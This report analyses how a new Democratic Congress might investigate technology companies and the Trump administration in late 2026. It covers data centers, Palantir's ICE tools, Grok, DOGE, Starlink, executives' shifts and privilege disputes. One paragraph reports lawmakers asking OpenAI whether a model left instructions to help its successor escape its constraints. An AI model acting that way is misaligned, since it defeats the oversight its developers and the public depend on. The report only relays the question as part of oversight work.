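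Meta's best objection would be that local permits and state tax breaks are not Congress's business. That objection is weakest against the first and last requests, because they concern members of Congress and federal agencies. The others need to be tied to a proposed law, such as a ban on NDAs for projects that use federal land or money. A ban limited to those projects would be safer than a national one, which would raise disputes over how far Congress can dictate terms to state and local officials. House Oversight is better placed to issue the subpoena than Raskin's Judiciary Committee, because House rules let Oversight investigate almost any subject. Judiciary would have to tie electricity forecasts to its work on antitrust and civil liberties.

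Meta could also claim that the files contain trade secrets. Landry made a version of this argument when he told Louisiana Radio Network that companies do not want their plans to leak before they "close the deal." The argument is reasonable while a company is still buying land, because a seller who knows that Meta is the buyer can ask for a higher price. It is weak for Richland Parish, where the deal is done, but Meta could reasonably ask to black out sites it has not announced. The NDAs would not excuse Meta from complying, because a private contract cannot override a valid subpoena.

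Meta might say that there is nothing left to investigate because it has dropped its NDAs. That objection would probably fail in court, since Congress could still legislate to stop companies from bringing them back. It might work in negotiations, particularly if Meta offered to hand over the agreements and asked the committee to drop its other requests.

The committee can start gathering evidence before Meta responds, because officials whose NDAs have ended can now talk and public-records requests have already produced some of the agreements. David Cuillier, who directs a freedom-of-information project at the University of Florida, objected to an agreement that required Louisiana to seek court protection against records requests and let a company veto public statements, according to 10/12 Industry Report's *NDAs have become central to the pursuit of Louisiana megaprojects*. Staff could first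 collect the agreements from parishes and counties, then use them to check whether Meta's production was complete. This evidence would mostly concern Meta's treatment of residents, and only the last request could show whether the company had asked Trump's administration for help.

### AI companies and the rules they wanted

Before the election, Basu expected Democrats to ask AI leaders whether they had pressed Trump to back off safety regulation. The administration has sided with the industry on state AI laws. Several large AI companies had argued that a patchwork of state rules would slow them down. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed freeze on such laws from a budget bill. That December, Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then Trump's AI adviser, had championed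 the order.

None of this is secret, and lobbying for a weaker rule is legal. Investigators could still learn who asked for which provisions and whether any company sent the White House text that ended up in the order. They would not find this in federal lobbying reports, which list subjects and agencies but not what lobbyists wrote. A committee could subpoena companies' emails with Sacks and other officials, any draft language the companies sent, and their notes from meetings such as the one Trump held with AI executives on 29 September 2026.

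Companies would object that the First Amendment protects their right to petition the government. That argument is stronger for a company's internal political strategy than for a draft it sent to an official, so a committee could start with the messages companies exchanged with the government. Senate Commerce and House Energy and Commerce have the clearest authority. Congress could also require officials to publish any text that outside companies propose for an executive order.

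The 23 questions House Democrats sent OpenAI in August covered a different part of AI policy. One was whether a model had left instructions to help its successor escape its constraints, Stanciuc reported. The answer would be in test results, system logs and incident reports, and a committee would need technical staff to read them. Publishing the details could help people attack the systems, so OpenAI would have a good reason to ask for a private review. Such an inquiry could lead to a law requiring companies to report serious incidents to a federal agency. The inquiry has little to do with whether OpenAI's executives are on good terms with Trump.

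### Grok and the capture of Maduro

US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January 2026. Verma's two anonymous sources said the House was preparing to investigate Trump's use of Grok, the chatbot made by Musk's AI company, to plan the operation. No named lawmaker confirms this in Verma's article.

The evidence that Democrats want Trump's chatbot records is firmer. In a letter released on 30 October, Raskin and Garcia asked him to preserve any prompts he had given Grok, OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude while carrying out his duties, along with the answers. They also asked for a briefing by 11 November. *House Democrats Demand Trump Preserve Grok AI Chats After TIME Report* (Cortellessa, 2026) traces the letter to an Oval Office meeting between Trump and Musk in December 2025. An official who was there told TIME that Trump spent hours asking Grok about his presidency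 and his legacy.

That meeting took place within weeks of the raid, but asking questions about a legacy is very different from planning a military operation. The Wall Street Journal reported in February 2026 that the military had used a different chatbot, Claude, in the operation, through Anthropic's partnership with Palantir. The Pentagon announced its plan to put Grok on its own networks in December 2025 and was still preparing to do so after the raid. Both accounts could be true if Trump consulted Grok himself while officers used Claude, and the prompts would help show whether that happened.

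The White House may have copies of the prompts, and SpaceXAI may have them on its servers, with the times and the account that sent them. If Trump used Musk's account or phone, the company's log might be the only complete record. But a subpoena for that log would face obstacles that an ordinary request for company emails would not. Trump could sue to stop the company from complying, as he did with his bankers and accountants, and claim executive privilege. The company could cite the Stored Communications Act, which restricts providers from disclosing the contents of users' messages and has no explicit exception for congressional subpoenas. It is unsettled whether the act covers chatbot conversations.

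House Oversight has authority over federal records, and House Armed Services has authority over the operation. Much of the evidence on military planning would be classified, so Armed Services would probably have to work in private. Congress could amend the Presidential Records Act, which requires presidents to preserve records of their official work, to mention chatbot prompts. It could also restrict the use of commercial chatbots in planning attacks.

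### Palantir and immigration enforcement

In April 2025, Immigration and Customs Enforcement, or ICE, gave Palantir a contract worth about $30 million to build a system called ImmigrationOS. ICE wanted the system to help choose people for deportation, track those who leave on their own, and manage cases from arrest to removal. Palantir had supplied ICE with case-management software for more than a decade.

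In January 2026 the technology news site 404 Media described another Palantir tool, called ELITE. It shows possible deportation targets on a map, opens a file on each person and scores how likely an address is to be current. Some of the addresses came from the federal health department. Congress could address whether immigration agents should be able to search information people gave the government to get medical care.

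A committee could follow up the 2025 letter from Ron Wyden and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez by subpoenaing Palantir's contracts, user manuals, lists of connected databases and any warnings its engineers gave about errors. The manuals might be the best place to start, because they describe what agents can do with the software and are easier to collect than years of email.

Palantir could probably tell a committee less about individual arrests. The company says its customers control their own data, and ICE would hold many of the records of who searched for whom. If ICE refused to provide them, the committee might learn what the software allows but not how often agents misused it. House Homeland Security and House Judiciary both oversee immigration enforcement. A law resulting from an inquiry could limit which records ICE may combine or require regular audits of searches.

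### Apple and the immigration apps

Verma reported that lawmakers were looking at Apple for hosting "tracking apps" used by ICE. The article does not name the apps, and the description fits poorly with Apple's best-known dispute on this subject, which was over ICEBlock. Members of the public used that app to track immigration agents by reporting where they had seen them. Apple removed it in October 2025 after Pam Bondi, then the attorney general, demanded its removal. The company cited information from law enforcement about risks to officers' safety.

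ICE has its own apps, including Mobile Fortify, which agents use to photograph a person's face and search government databases for a match. But an agency can install software on its staff's phones without offering it to the public, so Apple may have played little part in distributing Mobile Fortify. Before sending a subpoena, a committee would need to establish which apps it meant and whether Apple had reviewed them.

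ICEBlock's removal would be easier to investigate. The useful documents would be Bondi's request, Apple's internal discussion of it and any earlier decision by Apple that the app complied with its rules. When Jim Jordan sought similar records about the Biden administration, Raskin objected that employees had not described coercion, and Apple's lawyers could hold Raskin to the same standard. House Judiciary could consider a law requiring companies or agencies to disclose official requests to remove lawful apps.

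### DOGE and government data

Until May 2025, Musk led the Department of Government Efficiency, or DOGE, a White House project to cut spending and staff. Its employees gained access to systems at the Treasury, the Social Security Administration and other agencies. Democrats on the House Oversight Committee tried to subpoena Musk in February 2025, but Republicans blocked the motion 20 to 19. If Garcia becomes chair, he could probably issue the same subpoena without a vote.

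The evidence about Social Security is the strongest. In August 2025 Charles Borges, the Social Security Administration's chief data officer, alleged that DOGE staff had copied a database of Americans' personal information to a cloud system without proper safeguards. The agency denied that the data had been compromised. But in January 2026 the Justice Department told a court that DOGE staff had shared data through an outside server the agency had not approved. One DOGE staff member had also signed an agreement with an advocacy group that wanted to overturn election results in some states.

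The agencies hold most of the records, including the logs of who opened or copied a file. Musk and his former staff might have messages on their own phones, and his companies could identify employees who moved between their payrolls and the government's. A committee could ask the companies whether they had received any government data, but it should not assume that they had, because the public evidence concerns what DOGE staff did inside agencies and with the advocacy group.

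Musk could argue that executive privilege covers his advice to Trump, but it would not obviously cover his companies' hiring records. The Senate Homeland Security Committee could investigate alongside Garcia's committee. Congress could also tighten the Privacy Act, the 1974 law on how agencies share personal records, for example by barring temporary advisers from systems that hold information about their companies' competitors.

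### Starlink in Ukraine

Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, has carried much of the Ukrainian military's communications since Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022. That year, Musk refused a Ukrainian request to extend coverage to Crimea for an attack on Russian ships. He said SpaceX had never turned the service on there and that he did not want to take part in a major escalation. Reuters reported in July 2025 that he had also ordered engineers to cut coverage in September 2022, during a Ukrainian counteroffensive in the Kherson region. SpaceX called that report inaccurate.

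In 2023, Warren and two other senators questioned the Pentagon about the Crimea decision. In March 2024, Raskin and Garcia wrote to SpaceX about reports that Russian troops were using Starlink terminals. SpaceX and Ukraine introduced a registration system in February 2026 that cut off many of those terminals. From January 2027, the two congressmen could demand the answers they sought in their 2024 letter.

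The useful records on the 2022 dispute would be the coverage maps for those days, Musk's instructions to engineers and any messages from foreign officials. The logs should show whether service stopped or had never been available, the main point on which Musk and his critics disagree about Crimea. SpaceX could object that the maps would expose military positions, so the Armed Services committees would be better placed to review them than House Oversight.

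These events happened while Biden was president, and the Pentagon did not announce a contract for Starlink in Ukraine until June 2023. They therefore reveal little about favors from Trump, but they are relevant to whether the government should let one executive decide where an allied army can communicate. Congress could require future contracts to bar suppliers from restricting wartime service without the Pentagon's consent.

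## How executives and companies responded, October to December 2026

Most technology executives said little in public about the Democratic victory. In an interview Politico published on 11 November, eight days after the election, Palantir co-founder and chief executive Alex Karp said he had been a Democrat his "whole life" and that Palantir's products were "essentially progressive."

### What Karp said before and after the election

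In the interview, Karp used the word "progressive" eight times and said Democrats had "absolutely" corrected enough in 2026 to win back his support in 2028, according to Political Wire's *The Tech Right Pivots Left* (2026). He endorsed nobody. *Palantir CEO Karp open to backing democrats in 2028* (Mullick, 2026) reported that he opposed candidates associated with the Democratic Socialists of America and criticized the group's positions on Jewish people and Black Americans. He wanted to hear what Democrats would do about "economic justice." He also welcomed Trump's admission that the immigration crackdown may have gone too far, and said he had already made the same point privately.

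Karp had sounded very different during Trump's first year back in office. In February 2025 he told CNBC that Trump was "brilliant" at rejecting conventional thinking, and that November he called Palantir the first "completely anti-woke" company. *Alex Karp's post-election damage control* (Bellack, 2026) collects these and other remarks. According to Axios' *How Palantir's Alex Karp went full MAGA* (2025), Karp said in Michael Steinberger's biography of him that he did not want endless conversations about Trump "because the other side is totally irresponsible." He complained that Democrats would not act on immigration or Iran or talk about antisemitism. In the spring of 2026 he told CNBC that AI would take power from "highly educated, often female voters, who vote mostly Democrat" and benefit working-class men.

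Some of these statements are compatible. A lifelong Democrat can think his party is wrong about the border, and Fortune reported in April 2026 that Karp already called himself a Democrat but had said he would disown the party if its progressive wing took over. That condition is hard to reconcile with his new enthusiasm for the word "progressive." He may mean it only in an economic sense, since he also told Politico he was "still an economic progressive."

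### Whether he gives equally to both parties

Karp told Politico, "My giving is equal Democrat, Republican," a claim that public records can test. He called himself "very balanced," though he said there were things he would not disclose. *Eyes roll as 'anti-woke' CEO 'backpedals' on Trump to declare himself Dem* (Hilden, 2026) quoted the exchange at length.

His disclosed federal donations are not equal. These are six of the larger totals listed by LittleSis, a database of powerful people's connections:

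| Recipient | Party | Karp's total |
|---|---|---|
| MAGA Inc., a super PAC that supports Trump | Republican | $1,000,000 |
| Biden Victory Fund | Democratic | $410,000 |
| Cornyn Victory Committee | Republican | $100,000 |
| Democratic Congressional Campaign Committee | Democratic | $77,800 |
| Democratic Senatorial Campaign Committee | Democratic | $41,300 |
| National Republican Congressional Committee | Republican | $32,600 |

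Republican recipients got about $1.13 million and Democratic ones about $530,000. Such lists can count the same money twice, because joint fundraising committees pass gifts on to candidates and parties. But most of the gap comes from a single gift to MAGA Inc., so removing duplicates would not close it. Karp also gave $1 million to Trump's inauguration, according to *Alex Karp Says Palantir Is “Progressive” Now, Months After Fascist Manifesto* (Zhang, 2026). An inaugural committee is not a campaign, but counting that gift as Republican would make the ratio of Republican to Democratic giving about four to one.

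Karp gave $360,000 to Joe Biden and Kamala Harris's joint fundraising committee in 2023 and $1 million to MAGA Inc. a year later, according to Federal Election Commission records cited by the television station KEYT. In 2025 he gave hundreds of thousands of dollars to committees aligned with Republican leaders in Congress. The MAGA Inc. gift was larger than any federal political donation he had made before, according to an NBC News review described by Market Realist.

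Karp kept giving to some Democrats. Citation Needed, a newsletter that tracks political spending by technology companies, lists $10,000 from him to the Democratic Party of Virginia in September 2025 and $7,000 to Republican Senator Lindsey Graham's campaign in April 2025. His largest gifts, however, went to whichever party held the White House or was about to take it. Many executives at companies that sell to the government give this way.

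Karp's claim could still be true if he was counting recipients rather than dollars, or if he has given large sums to Democratic-leaning nonprofits that do not name their donors. Nobody outside his circle can check whether he made such donations. A committee could ask him, but he could reasonably object on First Amendment grounds.

### Jon Tester joins Palantir

Two days before the Politico interview appeared, *Palantir hires a former Democratic senator as it faces scrutiny* (Garrett, 2026) reported that the company had hired Jon Tester, a Montana Democrat who lost his Senate seat in 2024. Tester joined Karp for the interview, and Politico described his job as advising Palantir ahead of possible congressional investigations. *Former U.S. Sen. Jon Tester takes advisory role with Palantir* (Lloyd, 2026) reported that Tester called the role "consulting" and said it fit his record on privacy.

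Tester defended Palantir by saying it "believes in privacy," as Common Dreams' *Former Dem Senator Jon Tester Joins Tech Giant Palantir* (2026) reported. Progressives were unconvinced, largely because of Palantir's immigration contracts. The journalist Zaid Jilani called Tester a "corrupt windbag," according to Raw Story's *Backlash erupts as ex-Dem senator makes ‘depressing’ move to Trump-tied tech giant* (2026). Karp had previously given $20,000 to Tester's campaign.

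Federal law bars former senators from lobbying Congress for two years after they leave office. Tester's term ended on 3 January 2025, so his ban ends as the new Democratic majority takes over. Until then he can advise Palantir on how committee chairs think but cannot lobby them on its behalf. He has not said that he plans to lobby afterward.

The hire is better evidence than the interview that Palantir is worried about Congress, because the company chose someone with the contacts it would need there. It is not evidence that Palantir has something to hide, since companies routinely hire former members of Congress from whichever party has just won.

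### Fear of investigation, or a party that changed

Karp's critics think he is trying to protect himself. Bellack, who writes a newsletter about the power of technology platforms, argued that Karp hoped the new Congress would not make him testify or take away his government contracts. The political commentator Christopher Hale wrote on X, "The public backpedaling begins."

Karp says his views stayed the same while the Democrats drifted away from him and then came back. Some evidence supports the first half of this account. According to Steinberger in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), Karp had grown discouraged by the left's criticism of Palantir, and Hamas's attack on Israel in October 2023 cemented his move to the right. That December, while he was still a large Democratic donor, Karp warned publicly that he was giving to Republicans. He could not have known then that Trump would win, so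 the warning is hard to explain as an attempt to please a president.

His claim that the party came back to him is harder to verify. He announced it just after Democrats won the power to subpoena him. Even in April, when he described himself as a Democrat, companies already expected the party to win at least one chamber.

The Revolving Door Project offered a third interpretation in May 2026, arguing that Karp had never been on the left and had only become more comfortable saying what he thought. On this view, his politics have been consistent, as he claims, but right-wing.

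Better evidence of Karp's motives may exist. Karp says he objected privately to Trump's immigration enforcement. If he did so in 2025, when the administration was expanding enforcement and paying Palantir for part of the work, the people he told may still have his messages. A message from October 2026 would help him much less. Palantir's records could show when it began talking with Tester and whether anyone gave the investigations as a reason. If Karp made large donations to Democrats with no role in oversight, and kept giving after the investigations ended, the donations would be hard to explain as self-protection.

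Karp could sincerely consider himself a Democrat and still have said so that week because he feared a subpoena. A committee would not need to determine his motive, since his contracts and dealings with officials matter more to its work than how he votes.

### Other companies change course

Some companies had begun to adjust before the vote. In late October, Meta announced that it was parting with Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer and a longtime Republican operative. *Big Tech's Left Turn* (Passantino, 2026) reports that Kaplan had helped build Mark Zuckerberg's relationship with Trump and had gone on Fox News to defend Meta's retreat from fact-checking. It attributes his departure to the coming Democratic victory, which is plausible, though companies part with senior executives for many reasons.

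OpenAI hired Jessica Schumer, the daughter of Senate Democratic leader Chuck Schumer, while Meta and Palantir looked for lobbyists with Democratic ties. The Financial Times reported these moves on 6 November, according to the Korean news article *트럼프와 밀착했던 美 빅테크 '역풍'⋯공화당도 '거리두기'* (김, 2026). AI companies were also discussing whether to call data centers "computing campuses," and were promising money for nearby schools and power grids.

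Companies were already recruiting Democratic lobbyists about seven months before the midterms, according to Raw Story's *'Bullseye on your back'*, which drew on a Politico report. By 30 October, Basu found that firms that had dropped diversity programs or paid for the ballroom were recruiting them too, and that some were pushing back against the administration. Large companies usually keep lobbyists with ties to both parties, so these hires are weak evidence that anyone's politics changed. They do show that companies took the threat of investigation seriously while Republicans still had a chance of keeping Congress.

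Kalshi said it broke with Donald Trump Jr. because his venture firm, 1789 Capital, had invested in Kalshi's rival Polymarket. But Passantino noted that the firm made that investment in August and that Kalshi did not act until the week after the election.

On election night, Sam Altman wrote on X that people "should not cede control of the future to superintelligence" and that this requirement should ultimately constrain AI progress. Passantino read the post as a gesture to Democrats, but it mentioned neither party. Altman had also met Trump privately as recently as September, according to a Reuters report cited in *Tech CEOs Bow Down to Their Democratic Overlords* (Tangermann, 2026). Of the executives described here, only Karp said he might back a Democrat.

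### The revolt inside the industry

The Washington Post reported on 9 November that Trump's technology allies faced a revolt within their own industry. For two years they had had extraordinary access to him while his administration cut regulation and embraced AI. After an election decided partly by anger about data centers and fears about AI, some technology leaders were planning "a dramatic shift in strategy," the Post wrote (quoted in Political Wire, *Silicon Valley’s Trump-Era Playbook Is Falling Apart*, 2026).

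Workers at OpenAI, Meta and other companies noticed that their leaders had not commented on the election, according to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Says Tech Leaders Misread Politics by Backing Trump* (2026). Zuckerberg had not addressed the results internally, and an employee at another AI company said its leadership had been "pretty silent on Slack." Staff worried about laws against data centers and how their bosses would deal with a Democratic Congress. MIT Technology Review faulted the leaders' judgment. It noted that Altman, Zuckerberg and others had gone to the White House five weeks before the vote to endorse Trump's "Super Intelligence" agenda, although polls showed both parties' voters opposed AI and data centers.

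Unhappy employees could be more useful to investigators than unhappy executives. Jim Jordan's staff learned from Meta employees that internal messages about the government existed, and Democrats could look for similar witnesses. So far, though, the reported complaints are about strategy and silence, and nobody quoted has alleged wrongdoing.

Some Republicans also wanted their party to distance itself from the industry. Brendan Steinhauser, a Republican strategist, said the party should send the technology tycoons back to Silicon Valley. Amy Kremer, a pro-Trump activist, complained that Republicans had gambled their majorities on AI companies' money while ignoring their own voters. If Republican members of Congress agree, executives will have fewer defenders when they testify.

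The companies' gestures will probably not win over many Democrats. David Graham of The Atlantic wrote that the attempts to prepare for life after Trump "are making them look foolish," as quoted in Political Wire's *The Tech Executives Flip-Flopping On Trump* (2026). A well-connected lobbyist might persuade a committee to narrow its request or extend a deadline, but a chair who has promised voters an investigation would find it awkward to drop it because the target had hired a colleague's daughter.

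### Elon Musk's money and threats

Musk had taken the opposite approach before the election. He put $445 million into Republican super PACs in the 2026 election cycle, Basu reported. The Financial Times put the technology industry's support for Republican campaign groups at more than $600 million. If that total includes Musk's donations, he gave most of it.

When reports appeared in October that Democrats planned to investigate him, Musk wrote on X, "Live by the sword, die by the sword." He warned that he would find out who was pulling the strings. Basu described this as a threat to retaliate against the Democrats involved. Musk did not say what he would do, but he could fund their opponents in the 2028 elections or use X to attack his critics' donors. Both would generally be legal. Using threats to obstruct a congressional inquiry is a federal crime, but a post this vague would be a poor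 basis for prosecution.

Musk's threat was less frightening after the election, because he had just spent an enormous sum on politics and Republicans had still lost both chambers. He could still alarm a member with a narrow margin or a credible primary opponent, but Raskin and Garcia represent safely Democratic districts.

His tone changed after the results. On election day he urged his followers to "Vote red today!" and deleted the post within hours. He also removed other posts that promoted Republicans or attacked Democrats, according to a Forbes report that Hilden cites, and over the following week he wrote more about his companies' products. He has not disowned his donations or offered Democrats anything.

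On 13 November, Democratic Senators Jeanne Shaheen and Chris Coons told Musk to preserve all records about Starlink service in Ukraine. SpaceX had restricted the service there in October and November 2026, during Russian air attacks on civilians. Passantino reported that the senators gave Musk until 30 November to confirm in writing that nothing would be deleted. Garcia and Raskin also sent preservation letters in November, but not to technology executives.

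The letter also links the Starlink inquiry more closely to Trump, because the new restrictions came during his presidency. Democrats want Musk's communications with both Trump and Russian President Vladimir Putin. Shaheen did not run for reelection and leaves the Senate in January, so Coons or another Democrat will have to follow up.

### What lawyers told companies to do

Law firms started preparing clients months before the election. In April, Skadden's *Preparing for Post-Midterm Congressional Scrutiny* (Hong, Ricciardelli and colleagues, 2026) warned that investigators might pursue companies with large government contracts or substantial lobbying. In May, Covington's *Today's Press Release Could Be Tomorrow's Subpoena* (2026) pointed out that inquiries into the White House ballroom had already made private companies' records a way to investigate the administration. It listed other companies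 that Democrats had questioned, including some that had dealt with the administration on drug prices, tariff refunds and energy exploration in Venezuela.

After the vote, Washington lawyers held emergency online briefings and met founders and executives in co-working spaces and bars, Verma reported. The lawyer who briefed executives online on 5 November also told them that a congressional investigation requires different skills from a lawsuit, and that the coming investigations would be unusually public. Headlines can drive away a company's customers even if it wins a legal argument over a document. Garcia and others had announced their plans in Instagram posts that users had shared thousands of times.

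Reed Smith's *Congressional oversight is becoming a boardroom issue* advises any company that benefited from deregulation, contracts or lenient enforcement under Trump to assess its exposure candidly. It recommends a single response team from the legal, compliance, government affairs and communications departments, because the first call or letter could reach any of them.

Suppose Norhaven Data, the imaginary data center developer, gave $2 million to the ballroom in October 2025 and won a lease on federal land the following March. In such a review, its lawyers would first turn off automatic deletion, including on executives' phones. They would then ask who had met officials, collect the messages, and put the gift, the meetings and the lease on one timeline. They might find a text in which the chief executive told a White House aide about the gift and asked about the land. They could not destroy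 it, but they would know about it before the committee did and could work out whether the full exchange made it look better or worse.

Raw Story reported that many companies were already following Daniel Suleiman's advice to contact committee staff early, which helps explain why one aide had 15 meetings in 72 hours. An early meeting can show a company what staff care about and let it propose a smaller set of documents, but it can also give staff ideas for further inquiries. Early contact is more complicated for federal contractors because, according to Raw Story, Trump has ordered them to "coordinate" with the White House before cooperating.

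Venture capitalists advised start-ups to close funding rounds before the end of the year. They feared that investors would hold back if executives had to testify or if Congress cut the Pentagon's spending plans. Verma attributes this to one person, so it may not be common. The advice makes most sense for young defense companies, which may depend on a single Pentagon program and have little cash to survive a delay.

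The lawyers giving these warnings also sell the service they recommend. Some firms used the prospect of investigations to seek new clients before the election, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Tech, pharma companies prepare for congressional scrutiny*. Several later pitched themselves as Musk's personal counsel, expecting the work to be lucrative and high-profile. Robert Kelner of Covington told the Post that his firm had been telling clients all year that "winter is coming," and that it had now arrived.

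Their financial interest is a reason to discount predictions about how many companies will receive subpoenas, which nobody can yet check. It matters less for the practical advice. Keeping and reviewing records would be sensible for a company with close ties to the administration even if no committee ever asked for them, since shareholders or a future Justice Department might.

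## The White House's attempts to limit what companies give Congress, August to December 2026

In August, nearly three months before the midterms, the Trump administration began preparing for subpoenas to private companies. Its lawyers concluded that the president could keep his conversations with outside advisers secret from Congress. After the election, officials suggested that Democratic lawmakers might be committing crimes, and on 20 November Trump ordered federal contractors to withhold whatever his administration considers privileged. Technology companies risk contempt of Congress if they obey the order and the loss of their government business if they defy it.

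### The two kinds of executive privilege

The Constitution does not mention executive privilege, the president's claimed right to keep certain communications from Congress and the courts. In *United States v. Nixon* (1974), the Supreme Court accepted that presidents need some confidentiality to do their job, but ordered Richard Nixon to surrender the Watergate tapes because prosecutors needed them for a criminal trial.

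The stronger kind, the presidential communications privilege, protects the president's own decision-making. It comes from the constitutional separation of powers and can cover documents written before or after a decision. In *In re Sealed Case* (1997), the D.C. Circuit applied it to messages that senior White House advisers and their staff write or solicit while preparing advice for the president. The court declined to extend it to agency officials.

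Any agency can claim the deliberative process privilege, so it protects many more people, but it is easier to overcome. It covers documents from before a decision that show officials debating what to do, but not bare facts or the final decision. A judge can set it aside after weighing how relevant the document is, whether the evidence exists elsewhere, how serious the matter is and whether disclosure would make officials timid in future. According to *Sealed Case*, the privilege disappears when there is reason to believe that officials committed misconduct. Democrats suspect agencies of doing favors for donors, so they would probably invoke that exception, but they would first need some evidence of misconduct.

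The Justice Department has long argued that the deliberative privilege also comes from the Constitution. A constitutional privilege would be harder for a committee to dismiss, because committees consider themselves free to reject privileges that judges created. One trial judge, Amy Berman Jackson, partly agreed with the department in a 2016 dispute over Operation Fast and Furious, a failed gun-trafficking investigation. No federal appeals court has adopted that view, according to Gibson Dunn.

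Even the stronger privilege can give way to Congress. In 1974 the D.C. Circuit held that the Senate's Watergate committee could get Nixon's tapes only if it showed they were "demonstrably critical" to its work. The committee failed, partly because the House already had copies for its impeachment inquiry. A committee seeking a company's correspondence with Trump might have to pass the same test. It would have a better chance if it were drafting a particular bill and could not get the facts elsewhere.

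### The August opinion on private advisers

On 10 August the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (OLC) issued a 21-page opinion on the president's conversations with people outside the executive branch. OLC's opinions bind the executive branch but not Congress or the courts. It concluded that the presidential communications privilege covers such a conversation if it meets three conditions:

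- it relates to official decision-making by the president;
- it involves or reflects communications with the president or his "direct advisers";
- it is confidential.

OLC defined a private adviser as "anyone the President consults outside the Executive Branch," including members of the public, state officials and employees of Congress or the courts. Under that definition, a company's chief executive becomes an adviser whenever Trump asks for their opinion on a coming decision, even without a title or contract. OLC reasoned that it does not matter whether the adviser answers to the president, because the president is the one who claims the privilege.

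The opinion is much narrower about which officials it covers. OLC did not define "direct advisers," did not extend the privilege to agency staff in general, and left open how far it covers other people in the White House. A technology company's dealings with the government are mostly with agency officials who award contracts, review permits and enforce regulations. Emails with those officials fall outside the opinion's main conclusion. An adviser's emails can also lose their protection if someone discloses them.

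Gibson Dunn noticed that OLC's reasoning sometimes also extends to the deliberative process privilege. If the administration relied on that reasoning, it could try to withhold emails between agency officials and companies. *Department of the Interior v. Klamath Water Users* (2001) would be an obstacle. In that case, the Supreme Court refused to treat papers that Indian tribes had exchanged with the Interior Department as internal deliberations, because the tribes were seeking scarce water for themselves. The case arose under the Freedom of Information Act, so it does not control a dispute with Congress. But a company bidding for a contract is also pursuing its own interests, and a judge could easily apply the same reasoning.

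The claim about private advisers predates the Trump administration. In 1974 OLC reasoned that a president could claim privilege over advice from private committees. In 2007 Paul Clement, the acting attorney general, supported President George W. Bush's claim over White House communications with outsiders about the dismissal of US attorneys. The new opinion also recounts how George Washington and Thomas Jefferson refused to give early Congresses certain documents. Congress has sometimes accepted such claims, but this history includes no court ruling that a president can shield a conversation with a business executive who wants something from him.

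The privilege exists to let presidents get candid advice, and OLC's best argument is that some of that advice has to come from outside the government. A president deciding how to speed up permits for data centers might reasonably want to hear from someone who builds them. But the builder might also ask for a permit in the same conversation. OLC's conditions do not clearly separate advice from lobbying, because granting a favor can be an official presidential decision too. A court that accepted the opinion in principle would still have to decide how to treat an email that contained both advice and lobbying.

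Courts have rarely settled such questions because Congress and the White House usually compromise, or run out of time, before a final ruling. In the dispute over the US attorneys, the House sued, and in 2008 a judge rejected the claim that a president's close aides need not appear before Congress at all. The two sides settled in 2009, before a court decided which documents were privileged.

Gibson Dunn advises businesses to put any expectation of confidentiality in writing before they advise the president. A written record could help a company show it met OLC's third condition. The guidance could also lead companies to mark every email to the White House as confidential advice, and a committee would have good reason to distrust labels that appeared only after August 2026.

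### Threats to prosecute lawmakers

On 7 November, four days after the election, Trump used a Truth Social post to accuse Democrats of threatening administration officials and Republican donors with investigations and impeachment. He called this "extortion at the highest level" and ordered the Justice Department to look into it.

The next day, Attorney General Todd Blanche refused to rule out prosecuting lawmakers. Pantazi (2026) reported in *Trump's AG won't rule out prosecuting Democrats who threaten to investigate* that Blanche did not name a law they might have broken or confirm that an investigation had begun. He said whether lawmakers could go to prison depended on what crimes they had committed. Blanche told CNN, "I would be very worried if I was a member on that committee," referring to the House Oversight Committee, which Robert Garcia is expected to chair. He also promised the Justice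 Department would provide lawyers for administration officials facing congressional scrutiny. Pantazi did not report a similar offer to companies.

A prosecution would be difficult. Federal extortion law mainly concerns obtaining property through threats, and Democrats do not appear to have demanded any. Reason's *Democrats' investigations could constitute 'blatant criminality,' says White House counsel* (2026) noted that neither Trump nor Blanche had explained how ordinary political rhetoric became a crime. The Speech or Debate Clause would protect lawmakers who issued subpoenas, and the First Amendment would protect most of what they posted about the subpoenas. Grand juries can also refuse to indict, as one did in February 2026 when the Justice Department tried to charge Senator Elissa Slotkin and five other Democrats over a video urging service members to disobey unlawful orders. Even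 without charges, an investigation can take up a lawmaker's time and lead to legal fees.

White House counsel Will Scharf then sent Garcia a letter dated 9 November, which became public two days later. He argued that Democrats had shown "a clear intent to transgress" the constitutional limits on investigations, and that threatening officials or issuing subpoenas to frighten them "may cross the line into blatant criminality." He added that using unlawful subpoenas to deprive citizens of their rights might "warrant further investigation." Barth (2026) quotes the letter at length in *White House Counsel Shreds Robert Garcia's 'Lawyer Up' Campaign as 'Blatant Criminality'*, a sympathetic article from the conservative California Globe. It was unusual for the White House counsel to send such a letter, because the Justice Department usually handles disputes over congressional oversight.

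Blanche sounded more conciliatory in Missouri that week. He said that "Congress has oversight authority. It always has, it always will," and that his department would keep working with Congress on subpoenas and letters. He denied ever suggesting otherwise, according to the Associated Press's *White House confronts Long Beach congressman over planned probes, claiming possible 'criminality'* (2026).

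On 11 November, Aaron Reitz, the US attorney for the Southern District of Texas, told Senator Richard Blumenthal to preserve all records relevant to his investigations. Reitz objected to a letter Blumenthal had sent White House ballroom donors in October, and called Blumenthal's efforts an "intent to deprive citizens of their core constitutional rights." The phrase resembles 18 U.S.C. 242, which makes it a crime for officials to willfully deprive people of their constitutional rights. To bring charges, Reitz would need a link to his district, such as a donor who lived there, because Blumenthal represents Connecticut and the ballroom is in Washington. Blumenthal replied that he "will not be intimidated."

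Blanche's remarks in Missouri softened the threat of prosecution but did not end the administration's resistance. The following week, Scharf told agencies to get White House approval before their employees agreed to testify to Congress. Committees now have another reason to seek witnesses and documents outside the government.

### The claim that Democrats are harassing donors and companies

The administration argues that Democrats want to punish private citizens and businesses for supporting Trump. Scharf relied on *Watkins v. United States* (1957), in which the Supreme Court called investigations conducted solely to punish people "indefensible." He cited lawmakers who had promised to hand out subpoenas "like candy," make a cabinet official "squirm," or use hearings to prepare for prosecutions. He also pointed out that Garcia had said he was motivated by "pettiness."

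Some of those remarks help Scharf, because Congress cannot prosecute anyone. But *Watkins* is a poor basis for dismissing a whole investigation in advance. In the same opinion, the Court said that bad motives alone would not invalidate an inquiry that served a legislative purpose. Scharf could not know whether a subpoena served one before anyone had written it.

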